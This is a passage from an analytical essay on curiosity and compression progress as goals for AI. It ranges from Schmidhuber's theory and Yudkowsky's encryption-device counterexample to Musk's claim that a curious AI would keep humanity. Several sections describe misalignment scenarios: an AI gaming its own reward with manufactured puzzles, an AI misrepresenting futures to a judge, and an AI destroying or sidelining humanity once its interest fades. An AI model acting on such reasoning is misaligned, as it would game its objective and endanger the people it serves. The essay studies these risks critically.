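That's hard to reconcile with believing that one utility function is the most moral, although people speak more loosely on stage than in print. Yudkowsky's objection is still worth examining because it applies to anyone who would make compression progress an AI's only goal.

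### A gigabyte of zeros

Schmidhuber expected an agent with this goal to do science and make art. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the agent would meet the goal better by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of data, sends the result to the agent, and later reveals the key. In Arbital's terms, science and art are π₁ and the device is π₀.

We can work through an example with 8 billion zeros, or one gigabyte, and a 256-bit key.

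1. The device picks a key at random, where the agent can't see it.
2. A short program stretches the key into 8 billion bits that look random. The device flips each zero where this sequence has a 1, and sends the result to the agent.
3. The agent stores what it receives. Its compressor finds no pattern, so the stream takes up 8 billion bits.
4. The device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the whole stream with an instruction to write 8 billion zeros and encrypt them with this key.

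Suppose the encryption program is 10,000 bits long. With the key and the length of the stream, the total is about 10,300 bits, so the agent earns a reward of roughly 7,999,989,700. The device then picks a new key and starts again. From the second round on, the agent knows the program, so each gigabyte shrinks to about 300 bits. At the 100,000 bits per second that Schmidhuber allows for human senses, a round takes about 22 hours.

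Schmidhuber's favourite example of a discovery is Newton's law of gravity, which shortens the record of every falling apple. To compare it with the device, suppose astronomers have recorded a million positions of planets at 40 bits each, and Newton's law predicts all but the last 10 bits of each one. The law saves them 30 million bits, while a single round with the device saves more than 250 times as much. The astronomers' figures are invented, and the law would save more bits on a larger archive. But the law can be discovered only once. After that, new observations earn the agent almost no reward because it can already compress them, whereas each new key gives it something unknown that it can be rewarded for learning.

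Adding up the rewards over an agent's life shows why the device is so hard to beat. If the history starts out empty, the sum simplifies to

total reward = A − L.

A is the total code length of the observations when each is encoded on arrival by the compressor the agent had at the time. L is the code length of the whole history at the end. The best possible data therefore look completely random when they arrive and turn out to be trivial. Ordinary science can't match this, because part of what we observe is predictable from the start and part is noise that no theory will remove. The encrypted zeros come within about two parts in a million of the maximum in the first round, and closer after that.

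The example assumes that the agent hasn't seen the key in advance, because it could then predict the stream and would earn nothing. It also assumes that the agent can't break the cipher, which is realistic, since there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Although the agent built the device and knows that the message is all zeros, it can't tell which zeros the device has flipped.

The agent also needs a compressor that can use a key. A neural network that adjusts its connections a little at a time probably couldn't turn 256 bits into a working decryption program. And the agent has to be able to think of the device and build it, so tests on a weak agent might not reveal the problem.

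### Slow programs

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes a problem similar to Yudkowsky's, which he heard from Steve Rayhawk in 2009. A good pseudorandom number generator turns a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. The agent first stores the full sequence, then looks up the seed and needs only about n bits. By increasing n, it can make as much compression progress as it likes, though most people would find the exercise very dull.

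Looks also noticed that the result depends on how the agent counts the cost of a program. Even without the key to our gigabyte, an agent can write a short program that tries every possible key until the output matches the first few hundred bits of the stream, then prints the rest. The program is only about as long as the one that contains the key, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to run. The size of the reward depends on whether we let the agent count this program:

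| How the agent counts cost | Before the key | After the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, however slow the program | about 10,300 | about 10,300 | about 0 |
| Length plus the logarithm of running time | about 10,570 | about 10,340 | about 230 |
| Length, using only programs it can run | 8,000,000,000 | about 10,300 | about 8,000,000,000 |

If running time is ignored, the counterexample disappears, because the stream had a short description all along. Schmidhuber suggests the measure in the second row, which counts halving the running time as equal to saving one bit. The device then still yields some reward, but only about as much as a small puzzle would. (The figures assume about a thousand steps to test each key and four to produce each bit of the stream.)

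But as Looks says, the theory is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every key. Schmidhuber's procedure evaluates a compressor by running it on the stored history, and this compressor would never finish. A real agent would therefore have to use something like the third row, unless its designers let it take credit for programs it has never run.

Looks proposed a different remedy, which he called weighted compression progress, in which the designers give each kind of data a weight in advance. Random-looking sequences get a weight of zero, while images of human faces and the knowledge in books get more. He thought this was less elegant but perhaps more practical, and closer to human psychology, since we care about faces and relationships before we've learned anything from them.

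The weights would rule out the gigabyte of zeros, but the device could encrypt a library. The agent would receive apparent static, which the key would decrypt into books. If the agent had already read them, it could replace the whole stream with a reference to its own copy and save nearly every bit. To prevent this, the weights would have to distinguish learning something from a book from learning that some static was an encrypted book. The designers would then be specifying which insights are worth having, and the number of bits would matter much less.

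Looks also doubted that people try to maximize compression progress. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value a reward r, t units of time away, at about r/(1 + t). Someone who discounts this way would take a reward of 6 now over a reward of 10 tomorrow, since the second is worth only 5 to them today. If both rewards were five days further off, they would prefer the 10. Such a person tends to rush to the easy pleasures in a complicated painting and tire of it too soon. Looks suggested that we get the most from works that control the pace for us, even when a more patient person could learn more from something else.

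### Expected progress

Schmidhuber's original reward comes only after the observer has learned something, so it is a poor guide to what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) address this in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* by defining interestingness as the progress an observer can still expect to make. *Position*, their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines it as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". This definition is closer to ordinary speech, since we often call something interesting because we suspect there is more to find out about it.

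To see when such expectations are justified, the two researchers consider how the shortest description of an object shrinks as we allow more computing time. It may stay the same length for a long while and then drop suddenly, when there is enough time to run a program that exploits some hidden regularity. Suppose the last drop came when the part of the description that states regularities was m bits long, and the search has since reached t bits. Under two of the three assumptions they try about which objects are common, the probability of another drop is roughly

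2^−(t − m),

leaving aside a correction that depends on the object's length. Each further bit without progress halves the chance, so after 20 bits it's about one in a million. The third assumption penalises objects that take long to compute, and leaves almost no chance of further progress.

They tested this by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. There were about 120 million programs in the first system, 34 million in the second and 2.3 billion in the third. When several programs of different speeds produced the same output, the researchers could see how the output's description shrank over time. In all three systems, the longer ago the last breakthrough was, the less progress remained on average. In the theory, how recent the last breakthrough was also matters much more than how large it was.

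This is a useful result about when to give up on a problem, but the new definition doesn't exclude the encryption device. An agent that knows how the device works expects to save 8 billion bits as soon as the key arrives, so the scrambled stream is extremely interesting under this definition. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that a new object is most interesting when it and what the observer already has help to compress each other. A 256-bit key that unlocks a stored gigabyte is an extreme example of this.

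Under the rule about recent progress, an agent that went 22 hours without a breakthrough would lose interest, but the device could send 100,000 bits and reveal the key every second. The last breakthrough would then always be recent, so the agent would have reason to continue.

The two researchers also answer the complaint that they ignore what an object is about. They say that knowing the content amounts to choosing better assumptions about how the object will compress. An agent might expect steady progress from a mathematical proof and very little from a noisy recording. Their answer is sensible, but it makes the device look even better, since an agent that understands the content can be sure of its reward.

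None of this refutes their paper, because they are looking for a way to help a self-improving AI choose what to learn from, not a standard for judging futures. The device is still a practical worry for them because they want systems that discover the richness of the universe without human guidance, and it might be easier for such a system to set itself puzzles and look up the answers.

### Compression as one good among several

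Someone who values understanding can accept the counterexample without changing their view much. It shows that compression progress would be a bad sole goal, but so would most things. Gold is worth having, even though turning the universe into gold would be a disaster. So compression progress might still have intrinsic value, alongside friendship, pleasure and other goods.

I.J. Good's colleagues at Bletchley Park learned a great deal when they recovered a key, but they valued the contents of the messages. The agent with the device recovers a key every day and learns only that the message was zeros again. If each bit saved had value of its own, these recoveries should be very valuable, but they seem to have no value.

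Giving each bit a small weight doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we count a billion bits of progress as worth one good day in a person's life. The device then produces the equivalent of eight good days every 22 hours, and a larger device would produce more. If we simply add this value to that of other goods, a powerful agent will neglect those goods and build devices. We could prevent that by capping the total value we assign to progress, or by counting only progress on things worth understanding.

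The second option seems closer to what people value. Understanding gravity or a friend's character is good partly because of what we understand. Compression progress may be a fair measure of how much someone has learned about a subject, but it can't measure whether the subject was worth learning about.

### The noisy television

Programmers have been building curious agents for more than 30 years. Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, received a reward whenever its predictions were wrong, on the assumption that it would learn from its mistakes. In 1991 he pointed out that such an agent would seek out noise, which it can never learn to predict, and changed the reward to the improvement in its predictions. The attraction to noise later became known as the noisy television problem, because an agent rewarded for prediction errors should keep watching static indefinitely.

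Many later researchers went back to rewarding prediction errors, which are much easier to measure than improvements. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents never saw the score, but many learned to play well. One found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Losing a life sends a player back to the start, which an experienced agent can predict, so many agents learned to stay alive from curiosity alone. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, they kept the ball going for so long that the emulator broke.

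These games contain little randomness, so the team built a test with more. They put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent also received a reward for reaching the end of the maze. It learned far more slowly with the television present, although some agents reached the goal consistently with enough training. The effect was therefore in the direction the thought experiment predicted but weaker, at least for agents that had another reward to pursue.

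Several of the same researchers tried a remedy later that year in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Their agent had to predict how a second, fixed neural network with random connections would respond to the current screen, rather than predict the next one. That network always responds the same way to the same screen, so the agent can learn the response for any screen it sees often enough, including each channel on the television. The method averaged about 8,150 points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. But once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. A television that never showed the same picture twice could still distract the agent.

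Other researchers train several predictors and reward the agent for finding things on which their predictions differ. With enough training, all the predictors make the same average prediction about static, and the differences fade. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to something like Schmidhuber's 1991 idea. They reward the agent when its model makes smaller errors than an earlier version would be expected to make. In tests with added noise, their agent explored more of a maze and scored higher on Atari games than the methods they compared it with.

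That is good evidence that rewarding progress works better than rewarding surprise. It is much weaker evidence about the encryption device, which is the equivalent of a noisy television for an agent rewarded for progress. None of these agents could have built such a device, and the maze didn't contain one.

### Curiosity in language models

Choosing what to learn has become more pressing with language models, because they can produce unlimited training material for themselves. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that a model trained naively on its own output deteriorates, a failure known as model collapse. Such a model needs a way to pick out material it can still learn from.

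Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language-model agent to predict how much it would improve at each of many goals described in words, and to use those predictions to choose what to practise. The predictions carried over between similar goals, so the agent didn't have to try every goal to estimate its progress. In their experiments, MAGELLAN was the only method that mastered the whole set of goals as the set changed.

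Rewarding surprise can also help when there is an independent check on the answers. In *CDE* (2025), Runpeng Dai and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, adding a bonus for responses to which the model assigned a low probability and another for problems where its estimates of success varied. This raised scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, by about three points over standard training. A bonus for improbable text would favour gibberish if it were the only reward, but here the model also had to get the answer right.

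Predicting progress remains difficult. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that an interesting example becomes boring once the model has learned from it, so what the predictor has to predict keeps changing. Measuring progress may take a full round of training, and when a model learns from thousands of examples at once, it's hard to tell which of them helped. Some researchers avoid these difficulties by asking a language model what people would find worth learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice but doubt that human taste is a reliable guide to what a very different kind of learner could discover.

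## Letting people or models judge what is interesting

We could ask people or language models to judge what is interesting instead of defining it with a formula. People can often tell an interesting problem from a dull one without being able to explain how. A language model trained on a large amount of human writing may have learned to do this well enough to stand in for them. In either case, we would need evidence that the things judged interesting are worth having.

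### Novelty search

This approach grew out of work with a formula. In ordinary artificial evolution, a program makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps the ones that come closest to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the goal and kept the designs that did something new. They called this novelty search. The novelty of a behaviour x is

N(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

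where d₁ to d_k are the distances from x to the k most similar behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it stops. If k is three and the nearest other robots stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres away, it scores 3.

Pursuing a goal directly can keep a search from reaching it. In a maze, a robot rewarded for getting close to the exit may settle in a dead end across a wall from it, whereas a robot rewarded for novelty gains nothing by stopping where others have stopped. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than pursuing the goal directly, in mazes and in getting a two-legged robot to walk.

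Novelty was a good proxy here partly because the maze was enclosed. A robot that keeps looking for new places in a closed maze will eventually have nowhere new to go but the exit. Without an outer wall, it could keep scoring well by wandering across empty ground. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and that the hardest part of using it is deciding how to compare behaviours. To address this, the paper combined novelty search with human choice of the kind used on Picbreeder, a website where users evolved pictures together without any overall objective.

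### A language model as the judge

Lehman and Stanley later joined a team that used a language model, instead of a person, to choose what is interesting. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers who write down a measure of interestingness keep getting results that score well on it without being interesting. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations. Rewarding learning progress avoids the noisy television problem, but an agent might still spend forever learning to lay out silverware in slightly different ways.

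OMNI chooses which tasks an agent should practise. It first weights each task by how quickly the agent's success rate on it is changing. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, along with some examples of good choices, and the model predicts which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task predicted to be boring by 0.001. If an interesting task and nine minor variations of it start with equal weights, and the variations are predicted to be boring, the interesting task's share of the practice rises from 10% to about 99% (1/1.009).

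Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks described in words, and a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of possible tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

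| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter (interesting tasks only) | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 14 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or more than 60% in the kitchen.

The kitchen result is the hardest to interpret, although it looks the most impressive, because the language model GPT-4 invented the tasks for OMNI, while the other two methods used randomly generated tasks that were mostly too difficult. Much of the difference may therefore reflect GPT-4's ability to suggest feasible tasks.

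The comparison in Crafter is cleaner because all three methods had the same tasks. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting. The language model's choices worked almost as well as those of an ideal judge they built for comparison. This shows that the model can recognise repetition, even when a task is reworded or combined with another, and that skipping repetitions saves time. It is weak evidence of how the model would judge cases on which thoughtful people disagree.

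### Inventing the tasks as well

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to tasks that a language model writes as computer code. Its system repeats five steps.

1. A language model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including some that earlier agents failed, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes the code for a simulated world and for the reward.
3. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it seems dull.
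4. A simulated robot practises the task, starting from what an agent learned on the closest task already solved.
5. If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the system modifies the task and tries again, and after several failures records it as unsolved.

In one run, the archive contained a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both, which the robot learned to cross. The robots learned 16 tasks in that run and failed six. The second check rejected only one task, so the model must have done most of the judging when it proposed tasks.

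Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no archive and one with no request for interesting tasks. They placed the task descriptions on a map divided into cells, and the full system filled significantly more cells than either alternative. They ran this test without training any robots, to save computing time, and assumed that every task could be learned.

A second test, with training, counted tasks that were new, solvable and interesting. The full system again scored highest, but a language model judged which tasks were interesting, and this favours a system that prompts a language model for interesting tasks. The map avoids this circularity but measures only how varied the tasks are.

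### Judging by results

Some newer systems depend more on results than on anyone's opinion. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both from 2025, language models propose new programs, and the search continues from the ones that work well when run. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, point out that this approach suits coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the outcome. Open-ended research has no such check, and developers of AI systems that do research mostly rely on automatic judges and occasionally submit hand-picked papers for peer review.

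A model's judgement may also differ from an expert's. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written paper reviews focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that human taste is the right guide for a machine, but they add that a language model has no special insight into what it could still learn. They also question whether it could tell a promising direction from a dead end in a field no human has explored.

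These doubts matter most to someone who wants a machine to make discoveries. When judging futures, a bias towards human taste could be an advantage, since those futures are supposed to be good for us. But even human experts may be bad at telling from a description whether something will be worthwhile.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In an earlier study by Si and his colleagues, experts rated research ideas from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as more novel than ideas from human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system built around the model produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The top-ranked ideas had therefore been selected for looking good on paper.

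Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. Each researcher named the topics they preferred, from seven in natural language processing, and received a random idea without knowing its source. Nineteen got an idea from a human expert and 24 got one from the model. They spent 103 hours each on average, over as much as three months, running experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who didn't know the source of the ideas either, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The scores, out of ten, can be compared with those the same ideas had received as proposals:

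| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first, but lower at the end. Their scores fell significantly further on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. If each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

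The researchers who carried out the ideas don't seem to have caused the fall in scores. They made about three changes to each idea, whether it came from a person or the model, and altered only details of the experiments. Reviewers rated both groups of projects as almost equally faithful to the original ideas. Six of the model's ideas had called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Reviewers had been excited about one of these ideas in large part because it promised ratings by native speakers of several languages. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas.

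A more likely cause is that reviewers of the proposals tended to assume the ideas would work. One wrote that an idea was exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the results had improved. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, which breaks the study's reasoning into steps, attributes the problem to both the ideas and the judges.

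Excitement is the score closest to interestingness, and it poorly predicted how exciting the same idea would seem once somebody had tried it. The correlation between the scores before and after the idea was tried was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for the model's. With only 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.32 could easily be chance, so there's no good evidence that exciting ideas turn out worse, but neither group provides much evidence that they turn out better. Excitement was therefore a weak predictor for human ideas too, although reviewers' scores are noisy, which weakens any correlation.

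The final scores are also opinions, so the study compares judgements made before and after seeing results. It covers only new ways of prompting language models and uses a 2024 model that later ones have far surpassed. Si and colleagues call for replications with more people and a wider range of ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports the original scores, not new ones.

### Attention as a vote

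Social media companies measure interest on a much larger scale, by recording what people do. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or stay on it for at least two minutes. If attention were a good measure of worth, people would mostly be glad to see the posts this ranking selects.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

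The table shows how the posts chosen by engagement differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers about the recent posts varied:

| What the participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, politics only | +0.75 |
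| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |

The engagement ranking was slightly better than ranking by recency at finding posts people wanted, but worse for political posts. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. An engineer who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred it, and wouldn't have noticed that they didn't want the political posts it chose.

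Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's posts, about 20 in all, by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them, did not, or were indifferent. The top ten posts expressed less anger and more happiness than those in the engagement ranking. But asking people what they want has problems too, because the drop in political hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The experiment may also understate the effect such a ranking could have, since the engagement ranking had chosen about half of the available posts.

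The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study recorded their reactions to single posts, not the effects of years of use. Its main comparison is still strong because the same people saw both sets of posts, and the recent posts came from accounts they had chosen to follow. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users after Twitter became X. They call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and trace the mismatch to tensions within engagement itself. If so, predicting more accurately what holds people's attention wouldn't remove the mismatch.

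### From tasks and posts to futures

A powerful AI would put a judge under far more pressure than any of these experiments did. Picking the best of 4,000 ideas is equivalent to making about 12 yes-or-no choices, since 2¹² is 4,096. An AI that settled 1,000 independent yes-or-no features of a future would be choosing among about 10³⁰¹ possibilities.

Garrabrant's circle model illustrates what this difference could mean. In its basketball-style example, where the correlation is 0.8, the proxy stops being a good guide at a score of about 7.8. The best of 4,000 random draws would score only about 3.5, and it would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ draws to reach 7.8. The real relation between interest and worth may be very different, but the model shows how a judge could do well in every experiment so far and still fail badly under a much harder search.

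Zhang and colleagues write that any model will probably reveal faults once somebody optimises against it. They expect the same of their own method, where a task generator trained to produce tasks that the judge model classes as interesting might eventually make the judge's verdicts useless. They suggest correcting the judge with more human feedback as often as necessary. That could work well for training robots, because a bad task wastes only some computing time, but it would help much less if the first serious mistake led to a future that nobody could undo.

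The judge would also have to rely on a description of the future, much as reviewers rely on a proposal. If experts can't tell which three-month projects will go well, they're unlikely to do better with the next million years. An AI optimizing for a high score might find it easier to write an appealing description than to create an appealing future.

A judge has an advantage over the formulas because it would probably reject many of the futures that score highest on complexity or compression progress. A language model would probably rate a universe of static as boring, and would soon give a low rating to a device that encrypted zeros and then revealed the key. It doesn't need a definition of interestingness to do this, because it draws on what people have written about the things they enjoy and care about.

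But people also write at length about wars, murders and shipwrecks, which are interesting to read about even though hardly anyone wants to live through them. A model that has learned what bores us has presumably also learned what we don't want to live through, so it would make more sense to ask it whether a future is good than whether it is interesting.

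## Whether a curious AI would keep humanity because it is interesting

Elon Musk thinks that an AI's interest in us could keep us safe. In July 2023 he introduced his company xAI, whose stated purpose is to understand the universe, and said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because he thought a world with people was much more interesting than one without them. In the earlier proposals, an AI would aim to make the world score highly on some measure of complexity or interest, whereas Musk's AI would aim only to learn about the world, and he expects our survival to follow from that.

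### Musk's argument

According to a Readwise transcript of the launch, Musk said that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity. He loves Mars but finds it much less interesting than Earth with people on it. He's clearly right if we compare people with rocks. Scientists can learn a good deal about Martian geology from a rover, but Mars has no languages, inventions or family conflicts to study.

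The plan also seems to avoid the need to choose whose morality to program into an AI, which NBC San Diego reports Musk gave as a reason for preferring curiosity. He also worried that a programmed morality could flip into its opposite. People call this the Waluigi problem, after a video-game character who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. Musk said that physics has no opposite, so nobody can invert an AI that sticks to reality.

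In February 2026, he also argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells. It would lose the information associated with humanity and never see how we might have developed. Schmidhuber notes in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could use all the rest would give up very little by leaving us that fraction.

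At full strength, the argument has four steps:

1. The AI is curious and wants to understand the universe.
2. It finds people more interesting than anything else it could do with the same matter and energy.
3. It never loses that interest.
4. It can study people best by leaving them alive and free.

Training may fail to produce the intended curiosity. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines rewarding an AI for curious behaviour until it uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might behave the same way, but once powerful it might prefer an empty solar system, where it could be certain of knowing everything. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone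 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI to seek the truth doesn't reliably make it care about truth. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The episode shows how poorly xAI could predict Grok's behaviour, although it's weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want. Musk hopes to trace such faults with tools for looking inside a model. Every company has this difficulty with every goal, so we can suppose that xAI overcomes it and look at the other three steps.

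### What Musk has changed

Musk still makes the comparison with rocks, but he no longer presents curiosity and truth-seeking as enough. In a November 2025 conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for an AI to value. He said it would be more interesting to see the "continuation, if not the prosperity" of humanity than to exterminate it. The phrase could mean that prosperity is likely or that it's optional. The difference matters because an AI could watch humanity continue without helping it prosper.

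On the Dwarkesh Podcast three months later, Musk tried to derive more from the goal of understanding the universe. He argued that an AI has to exist to understand anything, so it would want intelligence to last and spread. He said it would also want more intelligence of different types and would be curious about where humanity was going. He expected mostly robots to colonise the galaxy and didn't think people would control an AI vastly more intelligent than themselves. He called all this a matter of probability. He also said he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, but an AI wouldn't need that reminder if its curiosity already led it to do so.

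In his later remarks, Musk relies more on hope than on AI's curiosity. In July 2026 he told The Economist that people should "enjoy the ride" and that great abundance was the most likely outcome, according to Kahawatungu's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*. In August he wrote on X that he hoped AI would be kind to us, according to 1news.az's *Илон Маск выразил надежду, что ИИ будет «добр к людям»*. He then told the biographer Walter Isaacson that not even rich people would control AI, because it would control itself, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*.

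By December Musk wanted to give AI a particular set of values. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "imbue AI" with American values such as freedom of action and thought, which he said "are not worldwide". In 2023 he had recommended curiosity because it avoided the question of whose morality to program, but he has now answered that question.

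### More interesting than what?

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked Musk whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that humans are more interesting than rocks. Patel said humans might still be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into.

Being more interesting than rocks may not be enough to save humanity, because a powerful AI can choose from everything it is able to make. In Arbital's terms, π₁ is to watch humanity develop, and the danger is that some alternative, π₀, would teach the AI more. Alexander's example is intelligent lizard-people, which the AI might find more attractive after studying humans for a thousand years. A LessWrong comment, *Some quotes & few personal opinions*, suggests that the AI might cover the Earth with others of its own kind and marvel at the society they formed, and that humanity could seem utterly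 boring by comparison.

Musk replied to Patel that many copies of the same robot would add little interest. But the AI could make its robots different, and Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* why it wouldn't. Musk's reply shows only that a monotonous robot civilisation would be dull, and a monotonous human one would be dull too.

Someone who expects a curious AI to keep humanity could argue that this would take very little of its resources. An AI with the resources of a galaxy could build a million kinds of robot elsewhere and keep people as one more kind. If it values variety, the only biological civilisation it knows should be worth a billionth of the sunlight. This is a fairly good reason for it to keep some people, but a weaker reason to keep eight billion of them on their own planet, since a small colony would preserve the variety and leave room for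 other creatures.

The AI might also find the wrong things about us interesting. Alexander imagines it discovering that fingerprint growth is the most complex and unpredictable part of being human, while our food culture follows from a few taste receptors. It might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that Musk needs an AI that is curious about the parts of human life that matter to humans. When Looks tried to weight compression progress by what people care about, he ran into the same problem.

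Musk also moves between two different goals, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. Mowshowitz points out that the easiest answer to where humanity will go is "nowhere". Suppose an AI understands 900 of the 1,000 systems in its surroundings, and the other 100 are human societies. If it wants to understand the largest possible share, it can go from 90% to 100% by destroying the societies. An AI that wants to keep making discoveries has a reason to spare them, but it also has a reason to manufacture puzzles for itself, as with the encryption device Yudkowsky described to Schmidhuber.

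### When the interest runs out

Alexander expects a curious AI to find human flourishing interesting only until it has learned what it wanted to know. He compares it to scientists, who have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, he says, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Schmidhuber expects much the same loss of interest, though he's more cheerful about it. The Hindu headlined a 2017 interview with him *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, which sounds like the argument Musk made six years later. But in Scientific American he wrote that some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", and that most will be more interested in other things. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast,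 he said that AIs, like anyone, will lose interest in life once they understand it, and will then learn most from other AIs. His theory of compression progress predicts this.

He doesn't think the AI's loss of interest would kill us. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares us to ants, which people mostly ignore and haven't wiped out. But ants have survived because we don't want much of what they have, and a builder who needs the ground still destroys the nest. If we survived the same way, it would be because of the AI's indifference rather than its curiosity.

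Musk speculated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that we may be living in a simulation, and that whoever runs it will end it if it becomes boring, just as we stop running simulations that are going nowhere. Only interesting simulations would survive, so he thinks interesting outcomes are the most likely. According to Ekonomist's *Eğer bir simülasyondaysak*, he told Isaacson that if we are in a simulation, we should all try to be a little less boring. He was half joking, but an AI that treated humanity as he expects these beings to treat us would keep us only as long as we entertained it, and a war might entertain it as well as a golden age would.

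Sparing us would take so little of the Sun's energy that the AI's interest could fall a long way before we were in danger. Suppose that at first it learns as much from humanity as it could by putting the Sun's whole output to other uses, and that what it learns from us falls by 1% a year. Suppose too that what it could learn from the other uses stays proportional to the energy they get. What it learns from us would then take about 2,060 years to fall to a billionth of the starting level, after which it would learn more by putting our sunlight to other uses. These figures are invented, but they show that if the AI's interest keeps declining, our small energy needs only delay the danger.

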